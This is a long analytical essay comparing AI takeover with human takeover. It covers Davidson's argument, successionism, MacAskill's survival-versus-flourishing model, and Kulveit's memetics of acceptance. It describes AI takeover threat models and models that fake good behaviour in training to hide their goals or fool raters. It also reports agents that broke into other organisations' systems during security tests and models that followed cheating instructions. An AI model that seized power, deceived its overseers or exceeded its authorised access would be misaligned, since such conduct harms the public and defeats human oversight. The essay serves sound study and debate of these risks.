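Another participant thought comparing averages was still slightly wrong. One person's alignment work is likely to change the outcome only when the outcome is close, so the worlds to compare are those in which people barely solve alignment and those in which they barely fail. An AI that developers almost managed to align might keep some human values, which would make a narrow failure less bad than the average failure. The participant added that alignment work might also make failures less bad, which would be a reason to do it even where it doesn't prevent a takeover.

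### Davidson's comparison of two takeovers

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that if one person or a small group used AI to seize control of the world, the result could be worse than if an AI seized it. He calls the essay a rough research note and regards AI takeover as a serious risk.

He first compares averages, noting that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while he finds current AI models humble, patient, honest and kind. He thinks this difference comes from how each was formed. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly, because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. AI models learn from human writing that contains plenty of malice, but developers then train them on human feedback, which rewards answers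 that appear kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor a model far more closely than any society monitors its members. He expects future AIs to live up to human standards better than a randomly chosen person would, although he is very unsure about superhuman systems, which might earn rewards by fooling the people who check their work.

The average person doesn't take over the world, and perhaps the average AI wouldn't either. Davidson therefore compares only the humans and AIs that would take power, which makes both sides look worse.

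If an AI has seized power, its developers have at least partly failed to align it. Davidson also thinks people know much less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value. Most people like friendship, love, games and pleasure, whereas an AI might care about something that seems senseless to us. He draws this as two bell curves, with the AI curve centred on better values but much wider. A line marks how bad an agent's values would have to be for it to seize power. Because the AI curve is wider, the AIs beyond the line have worse values on average than the humans beyond it.

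Human takeover also selects for bad character. Davidson expects the people who attempt it to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and he expects some to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals might destroy us in pursuing them, but making us suffer would not be one of those goals. In the dictator's favour, he points out that many callous people mistreat others for personal gain, and a secure ruler with limitless wealth would have less to gain from it.

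Davidson then corrects his graph. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its restraint and less on its long-term goals. By restraint he means its drive to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. An agent with excellent goals but no scruples about how to reach them would also have a reason to take over, since it could do more good with more power. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the AI restraint, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. Some researchers think accepting human correction is an unnatural trait for a capable agent, and so especially hard to train. If they are right, developers could fail to train it and still give the AI fairly good values.

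### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much this correction can matter. Give every human and every AI one score for the quality of their values and another for restraint. Human value scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI value scores have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 2, so AIs are better on average but vary more. Takeovers come only from those more than one standard deviation below their own group's average in restraint, which is about 16% of each group. If both scores follow normal distributions, the expected value score of those who take over is

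mean − 1.525 × correlation × spread

On average, the least restrained 16% are 1.525 standard deviations below the mean in restraint. The correlation measures how closely values and restraint go together, from 0, where knowing an agent's restraint doesn't help you predict its values, to 1, where you can predict them exactly.

| Correlation between values and restraint | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
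|---|---|---|
| 1 for both groups | −1.53 | −2.55 |
| 0.8 for humans, 0.3 for AIs | −1.22 | −0.42 |

With both correlations at 1, AI takeover is worse, as in Davidson's graph. Lower correlations make human takeover worse, even with the same averages and spreads. The human correlation stays high because ruthlessness and callousness tend to go together in people. The AI correlation is low on the assumption that an AI's values can still be good if developers fail to give it restraint.

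If the human correlation is 0.8, AIs do better than humans as long as theirs is below about 0.56. Nobody has measured either correlation. A single flaw in training, such as one that taught a model to deceive its raters, could ruin both restraint and values, which would raise the AI correlation.

The comparison also depends on the cutoff. Very few people get the chance to seize a country, let alone the world, and those who try may be far more ruthless than the bottom 16%. If human takeovers came only from people at least three standard deviations below average in restraint, the expected human score at a correlation of 0.8 would fall to −2.63, slightly below even the AI score in the first row.

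The example also puts every kind of bad outcome on one scale. An AI that would leave the universe empty and a dictator who would fill it with prisoners might both score badly, but people who prioritize preventing suffering would think the dictator's outcome much worse.

### Competence, automated training and the verdict

Davidson thinks competence counts heavily in the AI's favour. The ruler of a technologically advanced world would have to deal with threats from other powerful agents and with inventions that could destroy civilisation, and a person might make a ruinous mistake. He expects an AI capable of taking over to be too intelligent to make one. But he notes that a dictator who followed AI advice could do equally well, so this advantage depends on the dictator not following it.

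His main doubt about his own argument is about how future models will be trained. He based his good opinion of AI on models trained largely to be helpful, honest and harmless. He expects future models to spend far more of their training on automated tasks, such as playing games, writing software and doing AI research, where a computer program checks whether they succeeded. This rewards whatever makes an AI productive, and might produce one that wants to make progress every minute, uses resources well and dislikes doing anything the task doesn't strictly require.

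Those are good traits in a software engineer, but an AI with few others might spend the future on something almost worthless to people. Davidson thinks such an AI would still care somewhat about being kind and honest, and would create a lot of value even if it wasted large parts of the future. Accounting for this worry in the worked example would lower the AI average. With the correlations in the second row, that average would have to fall from 0.5 to about −0.3 before the two kinds of takeover came out equal.

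The effect might vary by occupation. An AI counsellor would probably get a lot of training in kindness, while an AI that runs a factory would probably get very little. Davidson suggests training AI software engineers in virtual companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where people would sometimes check whether they had behaved decently. He thinks this would make them less likely to attempt a takeover, and better rulers if they succeeded.

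He is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". One LessWrong reader found the arguments reasonable but thought they suggested, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would be better on average. The reader also noticed that people were treating the title as a claim that human takeover *will* be worse. The essay compares two disasters and gives no reason to prefer an AI takeover to a future in which nobody seizes power.

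### What readers objected to

Davidson doubts that an AI would care about anything truly alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs pick up, so people could recognise an AI's goals. He also expects developers to work hard to make those goals good. A reader objected that neural networks trained by trial and error have often learned goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours may instead learn to identify the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs.

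Someone else objected that this is mainly evidence about whether an AI will want what we ask for, while Davidson's claim was that its goals would fit human concepts. The first reader accepted the criticism and granted that in simple cases, such as the ruler case, researchers can usually work out what the system learned and describe it in human terms. The reader expected this to become less true as systems grow more complex, but called that only an intuition. For Davidson's comparison, though, a recognisable goal isn't enough, because a universe full of rulers would be worthless even though everyone understands what a ruler is.

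Readers also disagreed about extinction. One argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI that takes over has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to our extinction. Another answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed soldiers and workers. This reader thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The first reader replied that most of what people want, once they are fed and safe, involves other people, even if a tyrant only wants them to cower. They conceded that AI companions might satisfy a tyrant too, but guessed that most people would still prefer humans.

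Davidson says that some humans may not care about human extinction, and a footnote in the version in Forethought's newsletter refers to Critch's account of successionism. If a successionist seized the world, human takeover could still end with AI replacing humans.

Several readers preferred a human dictator because people might recover from his rule. He could die or change his mind, and a cruel society can improve as long as people survive. Davidson replied in the comments that a person who seized power would ask advanced AI how to keep it, and others thought such a person might become immortal. These points weaken the argument from recovery but don't defeat it, because even a dictator who lives for ten thousand years may change his mind, and nobody can recover from extinction.

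The most important disagreement is probably about how hard alignment is. One reader accepted Davidson's reasoning if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. The same reader expected alignment to be harder for models that developers train mainly on results, as OpenAI did with its reasoning model o1. On this view, if alignment is hard, nearly any AI capable of taking over would be badly misaligned, including AIs that never get the chance to take over. In the worked example, the AI average would then start far below zero, and even a correlation of 0 wouldn't make AI takeover the better outcome. Someone can therefore accept all of Davidson's argument about restraint and still reject his verdict.

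Which humans would take over could also depend on how well companies protect their AI models. A reader who found the essay persuasive thought it was a strong argument for guarding models against theft. If security is poor, control will go to people able and willing to infiltrate a large corporation or a government. Good security would leave control with people less likely to be ruthless.

### How today's AIs compare with people

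Most evidence on how current AIs behave concerns ordinary conduct, and much of it is about advice. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such results because the dilemmas are so difficult.

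Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They used twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of the older model GPT-4, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. The judges were members of the public, business students and a small expert panel of academics and clergy, among others. They rated the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two without knowing who wrote which, they picked the model's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for members of the public and 55.5% for the experts, but the expert panel was too small for its result to mean much.

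In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants, before they had read any advice, whether they would prefer it from a human expert or an AI, and 72.6% of the choices favoured the human. The figure was 53.2% when participants read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3% when they read them with the labels hidden. People's low opinion of AI as a moral adviser seems to depend partly on not having read its advice.

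Other studies compare AI with people who set a lower standard than an eminent philosopher. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults judge moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates without knowing their source. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply that GPT-4's apparent advantage came from its style. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters preferred advice from two OpenAI models to popular Reddit comments on every measure, but the posts asked for help with well-being and self-discipline, and a person can give good advice about such problems without being morally good.

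*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) concerns a more creative task: finding a way out of a dilemma that seems to offer only two options. Human-written compromises won 29.3% of their overall comparisons with those of three models, and human attempts to reframe the dilemma won 23.7%. Humans did best on the feasibility of their reframed solutions, but still won only 43% of those comparisons.

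Other studies find that the models' judgements differ from people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which 940 people rated 60 situations. Two OpenAI models' ratings correlated with the human ones but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good actions as better, and bad actions as worse, than people did. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that nine models differed systematically from human participants in moral trade-offs. These results are evidence against the assumption that training on human writing gives a model human judgement. They don't show that the models judge worse, and someone with a low opinion of human values might welcome the difference.

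Evidence about what AIs do is less favourable to them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human agents and AI models that were told to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the finding covers some of the models that Davidson's readers had in mind when they praised AI's character.

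The humans who gave the instructions often behaved badly too. The Max Planck Society reports that over 80% of them cheated when they could set the machine a goal without spelling out how to reach it. A general score for niceness would miss how this result bears on Davidson's comparison. An AI that does whatever its user says is unlikely to seize power on its own initiative, but it would greatly help a person who wanted to.

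In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The agents failed to stay within limits while working on assigned tests, which fits Davidson's worry about task-driven training better than it fits malice. The incidents also make it harder to argue that today's models are better behaved than people, since most people given a test don't break into a stranger's computer to complete it. But a handful of incidents can't establish how the average AI behaves.

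Developers also assess their own models' alignment, often by putting a model in an invented situation where it could deceive its overseers or exceed its instructions. These tests come closer to measuring restraint than advice columns do. But a good result covers only the situations the developer thought of, and the developer has a commercial interest in good results.

### Pleasant conversation and real power

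An AI that gives kind and sensible advice in a million conversations has shown very little about what it would do with an army. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, it makes sense for an AI to attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and a chat about someone's marriage offers none. An AI that would seize power when it could and one that never would might both be pleasant in 99% of conversations, in which case even a million pleasant conversations would not change the odds of which one we have.

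Training may make an AI's behaviour a worse guide to its motives. One critic of Davidson argued that a sufficiently capable AI would be as nice as possible during training whatever its goals were, because being nice earns the reward and preserves its chance to pursue those goals later. Its behaviour in training would then look the same whether it was kind or a paperclip maximiser. This argument applies mainly to systems that can plan that far ahead. A weaker model hiding ugly goals would probably slip up, so good behaviour is better evidence about the motives of weak models than it will be about those of their successors.

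Judging well is also different from acting well. People talk more nicely than they act, and one reader expected AIs to do the same once they had similar opportunities and incentives. Another reader collected experiments in which older models played simple games of trust. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with about 37% for people. But in another experiment, successive generations of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. The same reader warned that a model has nothing at stake when it is generous in such a game, because it can't spend the money.

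A sceptic of this line of argument asked what would happen if researchers fooled Claude 3.5 into thinking it had taken control of the world. If it stayed kind then, and in every other situation that mattered, the sceptic thought it would make no sense to call its kindness only a role. That seems right, but nobody can convincingly stage the most important situation, control of the world, for a very intelligent AI. A model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, and one that really did control the world would face circumstances unlike anything in its training.

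The same problem arises with humans, since nobody can tell from a candidate's manners how he would behave as a dictator. But people have thousands of years of evidence about how human rulers behave, which is often dreadfully, and almost none about AI rulers. Someone who judges humans by the record of real tyrants and AIs by a chatbot's manners is comparing humans who had power with AIs that had none.

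### From some succession to the likely one

Kulveit charges that successionists defend a modest claim, that some succession could be good, and then act as if they had proved a bolder one, that the likely succession is good. This is called a "motte-and-bailey" argument.

Much of the best successionist writing defends only the easier claim that some possible AI successors would be good. Shiller's artificial creatures are happy and free of cruelty, Faggella's successor is conscious and endlessly inventive, and Christiano's good successor is one that people have checked. All three could be right about those beings without giving anyone a reason to welcome the AI most likely to take power, which would be one whose developers failed to restrain it. Davidson does address what an AI that seized power would probably be like, but his answer is tentative and depends on how developers train it.

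People who defend human control can make the same move. They retreat to the claim that a wiser humanity could one day do wonderful things with the universe, which is hard to deny, then speak as if they had shown that the governments and companies likely to control advanced AI will do such things.

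## How far doubt about human values should lower the priority of preventing takeover

Suppose the doubters are right that the gap in value between a human-directed future and an AI-directed one is smaller than most safety researchers assume. How much less people should then do to prevent a takeover depends on how much of the gap remains and on what else they could do with their time and money.

### The size of the stake

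Let p be the probability of an AI takeover, H the expected value of the long-run future if humans direct it, and A its expected value if AI takes over. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes that gives likelier outcomes more weight. The expected value of the whole future is then

(1 − p) × H + p × A

and if someone cuts p by a small amount Δp, it rises by

Δp × (H − A)

A human-directed future has value H, set here to 1, and an AI-directed future has value A. If a takeover would leave nothing of value (A = 0), cutting its risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01. If an AI-directed future would be half as good as a human-directed one (A = 0.5), the same cut is worth 0.005. Reducing the risk has negative value only if A exceeds H.

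Few people can be certain of A. Someone might have a 30% credence that the successionists are right and AI would make better use of the future than humans (A = 1.2), and a 70% credence that it would waste most of it (A = 0.1). Their expected A is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.43, so 57% of the original stake in preventing a takeover remains. Their credence in the better outcome would have to pass about 82% before prevention looked harmful. Greenblatt guesses that a universe under AIs that have taken over would have 10–30% of the value of a human one, which leaves 70–90% of the stake.

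Using H as the unit hides doubts that lower H itself. May's complaints about factory farming are reasons to think worse of humans but not better of AI, so they lower H and leave A unchanged. Suppose someone starts with H at 100 and A at 10, then decides that H is only 50. The value of preventing a takeover, H minus A, falls from 90 to 40. But the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone also falls, from 100 to 50 if nothing would replace us. So this person has little new reason to switch from preventing takeovers to preventing pandemics, though they have more reason to consider malaria or farm animals, where the benefits don't depend on the distant future.

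A smaller stake also doesn't call for a proportional cut in effort. If research on preventing takeover does ten times as much good per dollar as a donor's next best option, and the stake falls to 57%, the research still does 5.7 times as much good and the donor should change nothing. If the research started at 1.5 times as much good, it falls to about 0.86 times, and the donor should probably move some money to the other option.

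### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the long run. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Even if "billions" means only two billion, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save ten million lives in expectation, more than malaria kills in fifteen years at the current rate. Nobody could cut the risk that much alone, but the figure doesn't depend on what humans would do with other galaxies.

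How much the lives of the eight billion people alive now add depends on how someone weighs the far future. They are a tiny part of the total for a person who counts trillions of possible future lives equally with present ones, but most people don't count that way. Barnett's figures of 15 for misaligned AI and 100 for aligned AI already account for the people alive now.

The comparison of H and A also leaves out the wrong of taking power without consent. Some people would add this wrong to the gap between H and A as one more harm. Others would say that no gain in the value of the future could make a takeover permissible, so preventing it would be right even if A exceeded H. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in the Forethought essay series *Better Futures*, explicitly sets aside both just process and people's special obligations to those alive today, which he says generally favour preventing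 catastrophe.

A can also be negative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A = 0.5 and a 10% chance that the AI fills space with minds that suffer, making A = −5. The expected A is −0.05, so the stake is 1.05, slightly more than if a takeover destroyed everything of value. Someone who considered only the more likely outcome would put the stake at 0.5.

H can also be negative. In the discussion of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), one reader argued that human survival could be bad if most wild animals have bad lives, or if people create digital minds for their own use and those minds suffer. MacAskill doubts that wild animals will matter much to the total. The sun gives off two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects digital minds in our solar system alone to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. H therefore depends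 largely on how people would treat those minds. If H were negative and the AI would create nothing at all, the formula would count against preventing takeover, though people who give priority to suffering have other reasons to fear that an AI would multiply it.

People who compare two finished pictures of the future also tend to miss the value of being able to correct mistakes later.

### "We cannot tell" and "they are equally good"

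Many doubters wouldn't give any numbers, because they think nobody can tell which future would be better. This is different from thinking the two futures are equally good (A = H), which would mean that nothing is at stake. If they were exactly equally good, adding one extra happy life to either would make it the better one, but someone who can't tell which is better will be just as unsure after hearing about the extra life.

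The difference affects what people should do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A = 2 and a 50% chance that A = 0. The expected A is 1, the same as H, so the formula gives zero. But if people could find out which was true before anything irreversible happened, they would choose AI control in the first case and human control in the second. The expected value would then be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so finding out could be worth half as much as the human-directed future. It would be worth nothing if the two futures were certain to be equally good. A person who can't tell which future is better therefore has a strong reason to investigate, and to prevent a takeover that would happen before they had the answer.

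Others refuse to give even rough probabilities. If they will say only that A lies between 0.1 and 1.5, then cutting the risk by one point is worth anything from 0.009 to −0.005, and they can't use the formula to determine whether the cut is good or bad. They have to decide on other grounds, and both the danger to living people and the lack of consent count against takeover.

MacAskill raises a problem for people who think that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict how good any civilisation will be. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so they can't claim that preventing takeover predictably improves the long run unless they judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers do judge this, but he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to say whether,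 for instance, American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future. Successionists face the same problem, because their claim that AI would do better is also a prediction about the far future.

He does consider treating unknown civilisations as equally good in expectation when he discusses extinction. If humans died out but other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On these assumptions, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than people suppose, but it would still be worth something because another civilisation might never replace ours.

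### Where else the effort could go

People can raise (1 − p) × H + p × A by cutting the takeover risk p, by improving the value H of a human-directed future, or by improving the value A of a future after takeover. With p = 0.2, H = 1 and A = 0.1, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.009. Making the human-directed future 5% better adds 0.04, and raising A from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.02. So if people knew how to improve either future a little, doing so could add as much value as cutting takeover risk by several points.

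Someone who distrusts humans might start with those who would seize power. H is an average that includes futures under a dictator, which Davidson leans towards thinking would be even worse than an AI takeover. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship could last. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People with these fears should check that their measures against one kind of takeover don't encourage the other. Confining advanced AI to a single secret government project might make it harder for an AI to escape but easier for the project's leaders to take over. MacAskill would prefer a project shared by several countries, or one country with extensive checks on power. He points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control important parts of the supply chain for computer chips, which gives them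 some bargaining power.

Other work would improve the decisions people make if they keep control. MacAskill's suggestions include better voting systems, early discussion of what rights digital minds should have, and rules for dividing resources in space, which he expects will otherwise go to whoever grabs them first. He also wants AI advisers that push back when a leader asks for something selfish.

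A third option is to make a misaligned AI's values less bad. MacAskill distinguishes value-alignment (the AI wants to do good) from corrigibility (it lets people correct it) and control (people can stop it from doing harm even if it tries). Of the three, only value-alignment could still help after a takeover. An AI that cared about people to some degree might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it used the resources beyond the solar system. But MacAskill concedes that if developers failed badly enough for an AI to take over, they probably failed to give it good values too.

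Value-alignment can also conflict with corrigibility, because an AI with firm moral views may be less willing to let people change them. In the example above, raising A from 0.1 to 0.2 would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of takeover from 20% to more than 22.5%.

### Survival and flourishing

*Better Futures* is the clearest case of doubt about human values leading to a reasoned shift in priorities. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, whether from extinction or from a takeover by AI with valueless goals. F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

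He uses an 80% chance of survival (S) and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one (F) as an illustration, and says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating every risk to survival would then raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2 points. Ensuring that a surviving civilisation reached its full potential would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

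Forethought's *Supplement* to the series, which MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, tries other figures:

| S | F | Gain from perfecting F ÷ gain from perfecting S | Gain from one more point of F ÷ gain from one more point of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

The results depend heavily on F being low. One of MacAskill's reasons for a low F is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so a society can get most things right and still lose most of the value. With ten such factors, achieving 80% on each would yield only about 11% of the possible value. He thinks a world that nearly everyone today would call a utopia could fall this far short.

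MacAskill seriously doubts human values, since he expects people who keep control of the future to waste most of it. But he still wants developers to pursue corrigibility and control, and he claims that work on flourishing is roughly comparable in priority to work on survival. He doesn't conclude that AI would do better or that preventing takeover is unimportant.

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, so the estimates, taken literally, would make flourishing about 100 times as high a priority. That is a much stronger conclusion than "the same ballpark", and MacAskill stops short of it mainly because he is unsure whether anyone can make much progress on flourishing.

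The model also works poorly for some people who doubt human values. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose a human-directed future would achieve 10% of what is possible, and an AI-directed one would achieve 43% of that, or 4.3%. The takeover would then count as survival, and preventing it as work on flourishing. A person with these views can't use the table to decide how much prevention matters and has to use H − A instead.

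### Objections to the model

The argument weakens as the risk of catastrophe rises, and one reader of the launch post thought anyone who looked closely at AI alignment would put that risk well above 10%. But flourishing remains the larger problem as long as S is greater than F. Even if S were only 20% and F were 10%, raising F to 100% would do 2.25 times as much good as raising S to 100%.

Several readers doubted that anyone knows how to make the future flourish. One pointed out that giving digital minds rights could protect them from abuse but could also disempower humans, whom they would vastly outnumber. The same reader suggested that preventing extinction is often one of the most robust ways to bring about a good future. MacAskill accepts that any particular attempt to improve flourishing may not be robust. In response to the general doubt, he points to AI safety, which looked hopeless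 a decade ago and became tractable after people spent years on it. The comparison is encouraging, but similar progress on flourishing may come too late, since he and Trammell also admit that the work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

Readers also questioned MacAskill's claim that survival is less neglected. He thinks self-interest will eventually lead people to spend large sums on preventing catastrophe. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. A reader replied that each AI developer may see little point in holding back if the others won't, so everyone can end up taking a risk that nobody wants. People with a low opinion of human judgement should find this reply persuasive, because if people can't cooperate even to save their own lives,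 work on survival will stay neglected too.

MacAskill and Trammell raise a further difficulty that makes preventing catastrophe look less valuable. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, because most catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. The expected F in the worlds they save is therefore only 1.9%, so their success is worth about a fifth of what it would be if F were at its 10% average.

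One reader replied that competition between companies and countries makes AI riskier but has also driven much of human progress, so the worlds that need saving might turn out rather well. MacAskill agreed about the history but thought it a poor guide to a world with AGI, and said he felt torn between centralised and decentralised power. If the reader is right, the discount could be much smaller than a fifth suggests, or even become a bonus.

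### When less effort is a reasoned shift

A safety researcher who switches to preventing AI-enabled coups after reading MacAskill is no more complacent than the donor who moved some of her money to malaria prevention. The researcher can say which estimate changed and why the new work is worth more than the old, and she would go back if someone showed her that her estimate of F was wrong.

The reader of Barnett's essay who moved from AI safety to animal welfare is harder to judge. If they already thought the two causes did about equal good, even a small fall in the stakes of AI takeover would justify the move. But they cited misaligned AI "not being clearly bad", which means they couldn't judge how good that future would be, not that they had found it to be as good as ours.

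## Whether acceptance of AI replacement is motivated reasoning

People who do less to prevent takeover aren't complacent if their effort matches their considered beliefs. But people sometimes adopt a belief because it is comfortable and find arguments for it afterwards, which is motivated reasoning. If people come to accept AI replacement this way, their acceptance may not be a considered belief. Jan Kulveit sets out this suspicion in detail in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025).

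### How a comforting idea spreads

Kulveit mostly asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Some ideas spread because they improve people's predictions, such as the idea that a certain kind of dark cloud means rain. Others spread because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. When many people feel the same conflict, an idea that resolves it can spread even if it is false or bad for them.

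He lists five sources of tension about AI:

- **The builder's dilemma:** Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good.
- **Sadness at obsolescence:** Even if nobody dies, AI may make human skill, creativity and choices matter much less, and people grieve for this in advance.
- **Dread of catastrophe:** It is painful to think about losing everything of value, so people have a reason to play down the danger or see the outcome in a better light.
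- **Fear of being on the wrong side of history:** People like to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever seems inevitable.
- **Faith in progress:** For several centuries technology has mostly made life better, and warnings about AI clash with the expectation that this will continue.

One reader pointed out that some of these are conflicts between a prediction and a wish, since people want to be the hero. The same reader wondered how much of the account would still hold if it simply described motivated reasoning, without the theory of how ideas spread. Probably most of it would, because the five tensions don't depend on how the brain makes predictions.

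Successionism relieves this tension by letting AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks other stories are more popular, though. Developers may tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build AGI, that they have to be close to the work to make it safer, or that the risk isn't so high. These stories are hard to keep believing if a developer becomes convinced that nobody can control advanced AI, whereas a successionist can accept that and still look forward to the result.

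Kulveit thinks people assemble such stories from ideas already in circulation. Some of these ideas devalue humanity. If human life is mostly cruelty and suffering, risking its loss seems less dreadful, and guilt about animals and the climate can make replacement seem fair. Other ideas raise the standing of AI. Many people in Western countries grew up admiring civil-rights activists, so they may be receptive to the charge that favoring humans over AI is speciesist. Claims that human obsolescence is inevitable make it feel like destiny instead of defeat.

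He also includes the celebration of power and of the strong replacing the weak, but his example is poor. He quotes a passage from Andreessen's manifesto that paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. The passage celebrates conquest, but it also calls people the permanent masters of technology, which no successionist believes.

Chatbots may spread some of these ideas too. Kulveit observes that a chatbot persona can survive and spread by claiming to be conscious or forming a close bond with its user, because this wins it attention and protection. But developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious. He thinks the models end up promoting softer ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI, and is unsure what the overall effect will be.

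Doubt about human values is only one part of this account, and by itself it isn't very comforting. A person who takes May's complaints about factory farming seriously may have to change what they eat and feel guilty about what they ate before. The doubt becomes comforting when someone also believes that something better is coming, because then nobody has to reform.

### Builders who need to see themselves as good

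A developer who thinks her work might kill everyone can resign, move to safety research or change her mind about the outcome. Changing her mind is easiest, because she keeps her salary, colleagues and good opinion of herself. Kulveit expects the people closest to AI development to feel the most pressure to change their minds, and expects that pressure to grow as AGI approaches.

A reader complained that he should have said whom his account covers, since the average person has no such guilt to relieve. Someone replied that the builder's dilemma is only the first of the five tensions, and that they would bet some of the five affect more than a minority of people.

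Another reader doubted that successionists feel any tension, and thought Kulveit was assuming that other people's minds work like his own. This reader thought most successionists trust in progress and never seriously consider the downsides, so they have no fear or sadness to relieve. If so, their belief is careless rather than motivated, and a clear explanation of the risks might be enough to change it. This doesn't fit the colleagues who told Critch that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive, since they had plainly considered the downside.

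The psychology behind the builder's dilemma is also less secure than it sounds. In induced-compliance experiments on cognitive dissonance, researchers get people to argue for something they don't believe and then check whether their opinions have shifted to match. A developer who builds something she considers dangerous is in a similar position. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest attempt to repeat this kind of experiment across many laboratories, which failed. That is a reason not to treat the builder's dilemma as settled science, though everyday life still suggests that people often make excuses for what they do.

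### People who have given up hope

Someone who is certain that AI will replace humanity may have no connection with the AI industry and nothing to excuse. He needs to feel less pain about a loss he thinks he can't prevent.

One of Kulveit's readers compared acceptance of AI replacement with how people cope with death. Some accept that death is inevitable and conclude that fighting it is pointless, some avoid the subject, and some decide that death is natural or gives life meaning. To illustrate the last response, the reader borrowed Yudkowsky's example that people hit on the head with a baseball bat every week would eventually start saying it built character. Successionism resembles the claim that death is good for us, but the reader expected resigned acceptance to be more common.

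The reader considered all these responses distortions. Another reader objected that death really is almost certain, so accepting it is accurate. This reader took little comfort in that, but saw no reason not to think about other things while still alive. This is a good defence of accepting death, but it applies to AI only if takeover is about as certain, which nobody has shown. A person who stops thinking about a preventable disaster may also lose the chance to help prevent it.

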